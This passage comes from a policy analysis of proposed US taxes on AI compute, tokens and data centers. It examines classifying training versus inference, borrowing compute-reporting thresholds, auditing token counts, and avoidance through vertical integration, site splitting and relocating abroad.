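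The rates in H.R. 10044 are 2 and 3 percent while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and they rise when unemployment goes above that. PRIA gives the measure as U-4, which is slightly broader than the headline rate because it also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. An ordinary recession would raise U-4 too, so AI companies would pay a higher rate because of job losses they hadn't caused. The rates are also lowest while there are still the most jobs to protect, which is when Korinek and Stiglitz's argument would seem to support the highest rates.

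Even so, the starting rates are modest. A 3 percent tax on the $10,000 customer service contract is $300. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amodei has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use, and that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, was willing to pay 10 percent on tokens.

DealBook also asked Casar why Congress should tax a business input when many economists would rather raise corporate taxes. He answered, as quoted by TaxProf Blog, that AI use would grow as unemployment grew, while profits might have nothing to do with AI. That is a fair reason to tie the revenue to AI use. It doesn't address the extra cost to the firm that switches from $95 of AI to $100 of labor, but Casar may not mind that switch, since saving jobs is one of the bill's aims.

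Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, need a separate rule because there may be no sale to tax. Under the bill, the company deploying such a model pays if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This rule would be hard to apply. Suppose the law office runs a downloaded model and doesn't replace a paralegal who retires. An auditor could call that a reduction in workforce costs, and the office could say it had never planned to replace the paralegal. If the office instead doubled its caseload without hiring anyone, it might owe nothing.

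### Where training stops and inference starts

Casar pointed out in The American Prospect that AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. This tracking helps with tokens that somebody buys, but it doesn't help classify the large amount of computing that developers do for themselves, some of which is training and inference at once.

Reinforcement learning is the main example of training that includes inference. A model attempts a problem, often many times, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Writing an attempt is the same computation as answering a customer. Suppose the model writes four tokens for every one that the developer uses in an update. Writing the four tokens takes 8 operations per parameter and the update takes 6, so a law that classifies work by the type of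 computation would count 57 percent of it as inference. A training-only tax would miss that 57 percent, and an inference-only tax on sales would miss all of the work because none of it is sold.

Models also generate training data for other models. If the 500-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens to train its successor, that takes 10^25 FLOP, and the tax is $320,000 if it applies. This computation is inference, but its purpose is training. If the developer buys the same text from another company, the purchase looks like an ordinary sale of tokens.

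Developers can also trade training for inference, because a model that reasons longer before it answers can sometimes match one with more training. Suppose a developer trains on half as many tokens and compensates by having the model write twice as many for each answer. Under a training-only tax, its tax bill falls from $3.2 million to $1.6 million. But it uses 5 × 10^25 fewer FLOP for training and 10^26 more for inference, so it spends about $80 million more on compute to save $1.6 million in tax. At rates around 2 percent, a one-sided tax would sway only developers who were already close to indifferent between the two. A training tax steep enough to slow frontier development would also push developers toward longer reasoning.

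Much of a developer's compute may go to experiments and unreleased models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. Most of the research compute went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released ones. A 2 percent tax on inference alone would have raised $40 million from the company, compared with $140 million from a tax on all its compute. Inference's share has probably risen since then as sales have grown. A tax that counted only the final runs of released models as training would have missed most of OpenAI's research compute that year.

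### What a tax office could borrow from reporting laws

Some developers already have to work out their training compute for regulators. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use a compute threshold to help decide which developers have extra duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents.

| Law | Training compute | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | No test |
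| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue |

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, which indicates that a model counts as general-purpose if it can also generate language, images or video.

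All three laws count compute over the life of a model. The European total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and New York amended its law to follow California's closely. A tax office could borrow these definitions. They sort computation by purpose, which deals with much of the problem of reinforcement learning. California's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" also covers models that run on whole numbers. The office could ask for the records behind a developer's estimate and use the list of developers above the threshold as a first list of taxpayers.

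A tax authority couldn't simply tax the reported totals. Suppose the developer trains its model with 10^26 FLOP this year and fine-tunes it with another 10^25 next year. The cumulative total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, so taxing each year's reported total would tax the original run twice. The totals also leave out inference for customers, including the compute used to serve the model's 100 trillion tokens.

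The estimates are also too imprecise for a tax. The European guidelines let developers estimate their compute from either the hardware or the model's design, and accept a margin of error of 30 percent. An error that size matters under a reporting law only for models near the threshold, but under a tax it would affect every developer's bill. The $3.2 million bill, for example, could be anywhere from about $2.2 million to $4.2 million.

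### Jumps in liability at the threshold

Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, puts a compute threshold into a tax. It would make large AI companies issue enough new shares to the government for it to own half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would give the government 100 million new ones. The company would owe more whenever it issued shares to anyone else, so the tax isn't strictly a one-time charge.

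The bill applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI businesses. One such business is "AI services", which means developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 operations to train. The Treasury would adjust this training threshold every year to keep it equivalent as training methods improve. If developers could get the same results with half the operations, the threshold would presumably fall to 5 × 10^24.

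Compute affects only whether a company owes the tax, not how much it owes. If a company's only AI business is a model, it gives up half its shares when the model is just above the threshold and none when it is just below. The bill also covers AI data centers, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, so some companies would owe the tax regardless of the threshold. The imaginary data center takes in $981 million a year from running AI, so its operator would owe half its shares even if it had never trained a model.

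An annual tax on FLOP can create a milder version of the same jump. Suppose the law exempts training runs up to 10^25 FLOP but taxes the whole run once it exceeds that threshold. A developer who goes over by 1 percent owes about $323,000. The extra compute costs $159,000 to rent, so it triggers a tax of about twice its price. Developers would stop just short of the threshold, or argue about the last few percent of their estimate.

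If the tax applies only to the excess, the same developer owes $3,200 and has little reason to do either. The government loses some revenue because larger developers get the exemption too. The tax on a run of 10^26 FLOP would be $2.88 million instead of $3.2 million, which seems a small loss in exchange for removing the jump.

The law also has to specify whether the exemption applies to each model or to each company. A developer that trains three models in a year with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would owe nothing if every model had its own exemption. The U.S. Senate bill combines the receipts of companies under common control, and a FLOP tax could combine their compute in the same way. With one exemption a year for the whole group, the developer would owe $544,000 for the three models.

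## Finding the taxable compute and limiting avoidance

An auditor can't watch computation happen, so has to work from records that companies mostly keep for other reasons. The table lists the main records and their legal status in early December 2026.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip invoices and customs entries | Who bought how many chips | Where the chips are now | Companies already keep them for income tax and customs |
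| Chip registry | Who holds the chips today | What the chips are doing | A proposal |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it, and for what | In a pending bill, for exported chips only |
| Electricity meter | How much power a site used | Whether the work was AI | Utilities bill from it, and Virginia taxes from it |
| Cloud billing and customer data | Who rented computing, how much and at what price | Computing the provider does for itself | Ordinary business records, plus export checks on some customers |

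The records are more useful when checked against each other. Suppose the operator of the 100-megawatt site reports that its chips were busy for 60 percent of the year when the true figure was 80 percent. The reported use would take about 526 million kilowatt-hours, but the meter would show 701 million, and the operator would have to explain the other 175 million. If a site generates its own power, this check works only if the generator is metered too.

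The location check comes from the Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling AI chips to China. The bill would accept inspections, company attestations or a signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The signal method can work by timing the chip's reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of under 10 milliseconds puts the chip less than 1,000 kilometers from the server. That can distinguish a chip in Virginia from one in Shanghai, but not from one in Ohio, so it would be little help with a state tax.

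The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it, though they put nothing in writing. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the March text provides for "periodic" inspections, which a company might anticipate, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The larger problem for a tax office is that the bill covers only chips that go abroad or change hands there, so it would exclude all of the 70,000 chips in an American data center. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed by December 4 to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, but it was not yet law.

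Since November 19, an export rule has required exporters to get a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the export-control measure that multiplies speed by bit length, or about 750 H100s. To comply, exporters must find out where a customer's ultimate parent company is based, which a tax office would also want to know about related companies. But the rule gives operators no reason to record how an American customer, such as a law office, uses the computing it leases.

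The Commerce Department also proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. A compute tax would need similar information about domestic customers, so its drafters would have to write their own reporting rule.

### Auditing tokens

A token tax needs more than these records, because only the developer sees all the tokens its model produces. Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of audit, with the cloud provider acting as the government's intermediary.

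1. The provider checks the developer's token count from outside, by comparing it with independent logs.
2. If that fails, the developer pays on a standard number of tokens for that type of model, with separate figures for different languages. Norway's oil tax is the precedent: officials use a standard price in place of the one a company reports.
3. If that fails as well, outside auditors inspect how the model generates its output.

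The first stage is hard for three reasons. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one valid way, so a developer can report the split with the fewest tokens. The developer can also secretly run a cheaper model than the one it names. And many models write hidden reasoning tokens before they answer. If the lease summary is 400 tokens long and the model wrote 3,000 hidden tokens first, an outsider who sees only the summary can't tell whether the true count is 400 or 3,400.

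The second stage avoids counting but requires the auditor to know which model ran, so secretly substituting another model defeats it too. A standard figure is also a crude average. It would overtax a developer whose customers ask one-line questions and undertax one whose customers paste in forty-page documents.

Irwin and colleagues say that the first two stages are unsolved research problems and that, for now, an audit would have to go straight to the third. They meant the third stage as a last resort, because developers regard how their models work as a trade secret. They suggest research into secure areas on chips that could confirm a token count without revealing anything else.

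Much of this difficulty disappears if the tax is a percentage of the bill, which is how they would charge it. The auditor then needs to know how much the customer paid, and can check the developer's accounts against bank records and customers' invoices. The auditor needs token counts if the tax is a fixed charge per token, or if the developer gives the service away. A legislature that wants to start before the research is finished should probably tax the bill.

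Cloud providers are also poor auditors of their own AI development. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that is both cloud provider and developer, but nobody independent would then be checking the developer, so a government auditor would have to.

Companies that run open-weight models on their own chips are harder to tax, because their use produces no bill and involves no intermediary. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips, along with hardware that reports how the chips are used. A registry would show that a bank had 200 H100s, but not whether the bank was using them to run a language model or price bonds. It would also miss a small office running a modest model on an ordinary workstation.

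Electricity taxes don't close this gap either. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the one-megawatt minimum in Virginia and in H.R. 10102 leaves out anyone with fewer than about 700 H100s. The bank's 200 chips would cost about $2.8 million a year to rent, so a 2 percent tax would have raised $56,000. It's hard to justify much auditing for that sum unless a great many companies do the same.

### When one company owns everything

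Vertical integration, where one company owns the data center, the model and the service, is the easiest way to avoid a receipts tax because it requires no deception. If the site's owner stops renting out its chips and uses them for its own chatbot, it no longer has the $981 million of receipts and no longer owes the $19.6 million of tax on them.

Under Wyden's tax, described in an August white paper by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff, operators would pay a "low single-digit rate" on receipts. To limit avoidance, certain data centers would pay tax on the larger of their actual receipts and a deemed minimum calculated from their costs. The minimum would include part of the price of buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup. Tax offices already use a similar method, cost-plus transfer pricing, to price sales between related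 companies.

The staff give no markup, so suppose it is 30 percent. The site's chips cost $420 million a year over five years. Assume the building and other equipment cost $60 million a year, electricity $49 million, and wages and everything else $31 million. The total cost is $560 million, the markup brings deemed receipts to $728 million, and a 2 percent tax on them is $14.6 million. That is $5 million less than the operator would owe if it rented the chips out. The markup would have to be about 75 percent to remove this advantage. In a boom, when rents are far above costs, any ordinary markup will favor companies that keep their computing in-house.

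The minimum can also be too high. If the site took in only $300 million in its first year because half the building was empty, its owner would pay $14.6 million instead of $6 million. The staff are considering a limited credit for companies that pay on the minimum one year and on actual receipts the next.

Two tests would decide who is subject to the minimum. The first covers every data center that a "massive" operator owns, leases or operates, with a suggested threshold of $25 billion in data center assets at original cost. The second covers any data center, whoever owns it, if a company that spends at least $2 billion a year on data center services uses more than half of it. Similar rules would apply when a large company avoids formal ownership but controls a data center through loans or guarantees, for instance by promising before construction to lease all of it for many years.

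These thresholds are high. If the building and other equipment cost, say, $1.2 billion on top of $2.1 billion of chips, the site is worth $3.3 billion. A company could own seven such sites, all used for its own AI, without reaching $25 billion. The customer test would apply to it only if its data center spending, including whatever is counted for its own sites, reached $2 billion. Two big developers that each used exactly half of a data center would also escape the second test, though if they paid the owner a market rent, there would be actual receipts to tax.

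The exemption for pre-2024 equipment, which the largest operators wouldn't get, also leaves room for avoidance. The staff would calculate it from original cost, which doesn't decline as machines age. If old servers make up a fifth of the original cost of an operator's equipment, as in the staff's example, they reduce the tax by a fifth even if they earn only a tenth of the receipts. The operator therefore has a reason to keep obsolete servers plugged in. A rule that counted only the receipts from old equipment would be fairer but much harder to audit. Replacing the exemption with a fixed phase-in period would be simpler than either.

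Wyden's October draft would impose the excise tax and also remove tax breaks for data centers, including research and development credits, according to the Senate Finance Committee. The $25 billion and $2 billion thresholds are suggestions from the white paper, and Congress could easily change them.

### Splitting and relabeling

A one-megawatt limit gives operators a reason to divide a site into smaller ones. Under H.R. 10102, the 100-megawatt site would owe about $7 million a year, or $70,000 per megawatt. Setting up a hundred companies, each with its own meter and hall in the same building, might well cost less than $70,000 per company, though putting up a hundred separate buildings would not be worth the saving.

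The usual remedy is to add together everything under common ownership. That fails if a company rents a little space from each of many unrelated landlords. The November export rule offers a useful second test, which counts "linked data centers" as one if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A tax could use both tests. The linkage test needs care, since almost all data centers exchange data with others, and a bank's backup site shouldn't count as part of its cloud provider's site.

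Relabeling is only a problem when the law treats AI differently from other computing. A Senate bill from Mark Warner of Virginia would stop companies from deducting the whole cost of an AI data center in the first year. The Tax Foundation reports that the bill would apply to facilities used "at least 20 percent" for developing or operating AI. A company with 100 megawatts of AI work and 500 megawatts of other computing could avoid the rule by spreading the AI work evenly over six 100-megawatt buildings, because each would be only about 17 percent AI. If it put all the AI work in one building, the bill would apply to that building.

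The statute would also have to specify how to measure the 20 percent, since a building could be 15 percent AI by floor space and 60 percent by electricity. The simplest solution is to tax all computing in large data centers, as Virginia does. If a legislature wants to tax only AI, it could presume that every AI chip does AI work unless the operator shows otherwise, because the operator has the job logs and the tax office doesn't.

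Kravcenko, in *As the US debates taxing AI, why should Latvia care?*, expects a flat token tax to encourage companies to cache, reroute or reclassify activity. Caching means storing an answer, or part of the work behind it, and reusing it. If a thousand customers ask the same question and the model generates the answer once, the taxable tokens can fall by 99.9 percent while the customers get the same service. Caching also saves electricity, so whether it counts as avoidance depends on what the tax is for.

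### Moving abroad

A 2 percent tax gives the operator of a running data center little reason to move it. If moving shut the site down for six months, the operator would lose about $490 million in receipts, equal to 25 years of the tax at $19.6 million a year. It would save perhaps $25 million on electricity during the shutdown, but the chips would keep losing value.

A company planning a new site has no existing revenue to interrupt, and the tax is one cost among many. At 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax is smaller than the difference in electricity prices between many countries. The opening date matters more than the tax. If the foreign site would open a month later than the American one, the delay would cost $82 million, or about four years of tax. The company might build abroad even without the tax if the foreign site would open a month sooner. At a rate of 10 percent, the tax would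 be $98 million a year, about half of the $200 million profit in the earlier example, and companies would probably build many more new sites abroad.

Training is easier to move abroad than inference. The developer sends the data over once, waits weeks or months, and brings back a file of parameters. With inference, users are waiting for a response, but distance adds only a short delay. A signal takes roughly 70 milliseconds to travel from New York to Riga and back, even along a perfectly straight cable. That delay would be a nuisance in a voice conversation but wouldn't matter to the law office, whose summary takes several seconds to write. Privacy rules and customers' contracts may do more than distance to keep inference in the country.

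Bitcoin mining is the most dramatic evidence that computing can move between countries. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China had about 46 percent of the world's mining power in April 2021. The government then banned mining, and by August China's reported share was zero, while America's had doubled to 35 percent and Kazakhstan's had risen to 18 percent. By January 2022 China's share was back to about a fifth, apparently because of secret mining. But a tax, unlike a ban, would let companies stay and pay. Mining is also easier to move than AI training, because mining machines can run in a shed with a modest internet connection and have no customers waiting for results, while training a large model takes thousands of chips wired tightly together in a building designed to cool them. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of how fast AI computing would move to avoid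 a small tax.

In a seemingly closer parallel, Kazakhstan began charging miners 1 tenge, around 0.2 cents, per kilowatt-hour in January 2022. The levy's effect can't be determined from the country's share of mining, because that share was already falling as the grid operator cut off miners during power shortages.

Tax breaks for data centers provide some evidence of how taxes affect where companies build them. In 2019 Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated that 90 percent of the data center investment receiving the state's sales tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. For the 100-megawatt site the exemption is worth about $22 million a year, slightly more than the $19.6 million tax, so a state acting alone should take the risk of losing investment seriously. The estimate is less relevant to a federal tax, because a company that chooses Ohio over Virginia stays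 under the same national laws and near the same customers. Operators also had more choice of location in 2019, when power was easier to get.

Opponents of the federal proposals still think the risk is real. According to Leddy, the Tax Foundation's analysts object that neither Warner's bill nor Wyden's proposal captures "non-US investment in data centers", which could drive investment overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute warns that the business will grow abroad if America blocks data centers, but he predicts that companies will build them in the United States without subsidies because demand is so strong. If losing a subsidy wouldn't drive companies abroad, a tax of about the same size probably wouldn't either.

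Other countries would also have to be ready to receive them. Kravcenko suggests that Latvia could become "a compute tax haven of sorts", but one of its new AI facilities has a capacity of 10 megawatts, a tenth of the imaginary site's. Kravcenko also expects most of the taxable profit to stay wherever the models, contracts and billing companies are, so the haven would gain mainly construction, grid revenue and some skilled jobs.

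### Taxing compute that has moved

The Democratic staff leave open how to treat foreign data centers that serve the American market. They suggest looking first at how far barriers other than tax would keep companies from moving. Export controls are one such barrier, but a weak one against the companies most likely to be avoiding an American tax. The November rule added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it excludes shipments to qualifying companies with American headquarters, subject to reporting.

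Taxing by the customer's location is the most direct answer. If the site sold 80 percent of its computing to Americans, it would owe $15.7 million in either Virginia or Latvia, so moving would save nothing. But a data center's customer is often another company, and a developer could have an Irish subsidiary rent the foreign chips and then use them to serve Americans. The rule therefore works better for AI services than for data center receipts, because the final user is easier to locate. A multinational could still avoid the tax by signing its AI contract through a foreign office, unless the law bases the tax on where its employees use the service.

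Withholding requires the American payer to deduct the tax from payments it sends abroad. If an American developer pays a foreign data center $981 million, it withholds $19.6 million and sends it to the Treasury. The staff already propose this for data centers in space that are claimed to be non-American. Withholding suits large business customers, because auditors can find them, but a household with a $20 subscription can't be expected to withhold 40 cents. For household sales, the foreign seller would have to register and pay the tax itself, as many already do for value-added tax. When a company owns the foreign data center, there may be no payment to withhold from, so the tax would need deemed receipts, as it does for other vertically integrated companies.

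Neither remedy does much about training, because a developer that trains a model abroad in its own data center has no customer for that work. The government could tax American companies on their computing worldwide, and Trump's threatened tax on those that build data centers overseas would partly do this. But as Deutscher (2026) notes in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*, it is unclear which facilities would count, since cloud companies' foreign sites often mix AI with ordinary work. Amazon and Google also plan large investments in Germany and Finland, and a tax on those would penalize building near European customers as much as avoidance, while foreign developers would pay nothing.

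| Remedy | AI services sold to Americans from abroad | Training in a developer's own foreign site |
|---|---|---|
| Tax by customer location | Covered, if the seller registers | Missed |
| Withholding | Covered when a business pays | Missed |
| Tax on American companies' worldwide computing | Covered for American companies only | Covered for American companies only |
| Agreement between countries | Covered in member countries | Covered in member countries |

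An agreement on a common minimum tax would be the most complete solution, but also the hardest to get. Every country that stays out becomes more attractive to developers, who need only one such country with enough power and chips for a training run. An agreement among the few places that can host the largest runs would still be useful, because small tax havens couldn't replace them quickly.

Trade retaliation is also a risk, especially for countries that import most of their AI. When European governments taxed the revenue of digital companies, many of them American, the United States threatened tariffs on countries that wouldn't withdraw the taxes. Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure against token taxes and recommend that countries act in regional groups, since the European Union is harder to threaten than any one member. The United States would face less risk from its own tax, because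 American companies would pay most of it. The country would still be wise to charge foreign and domestic data centers the same rate, so that the tax doesn't work as a tariff.
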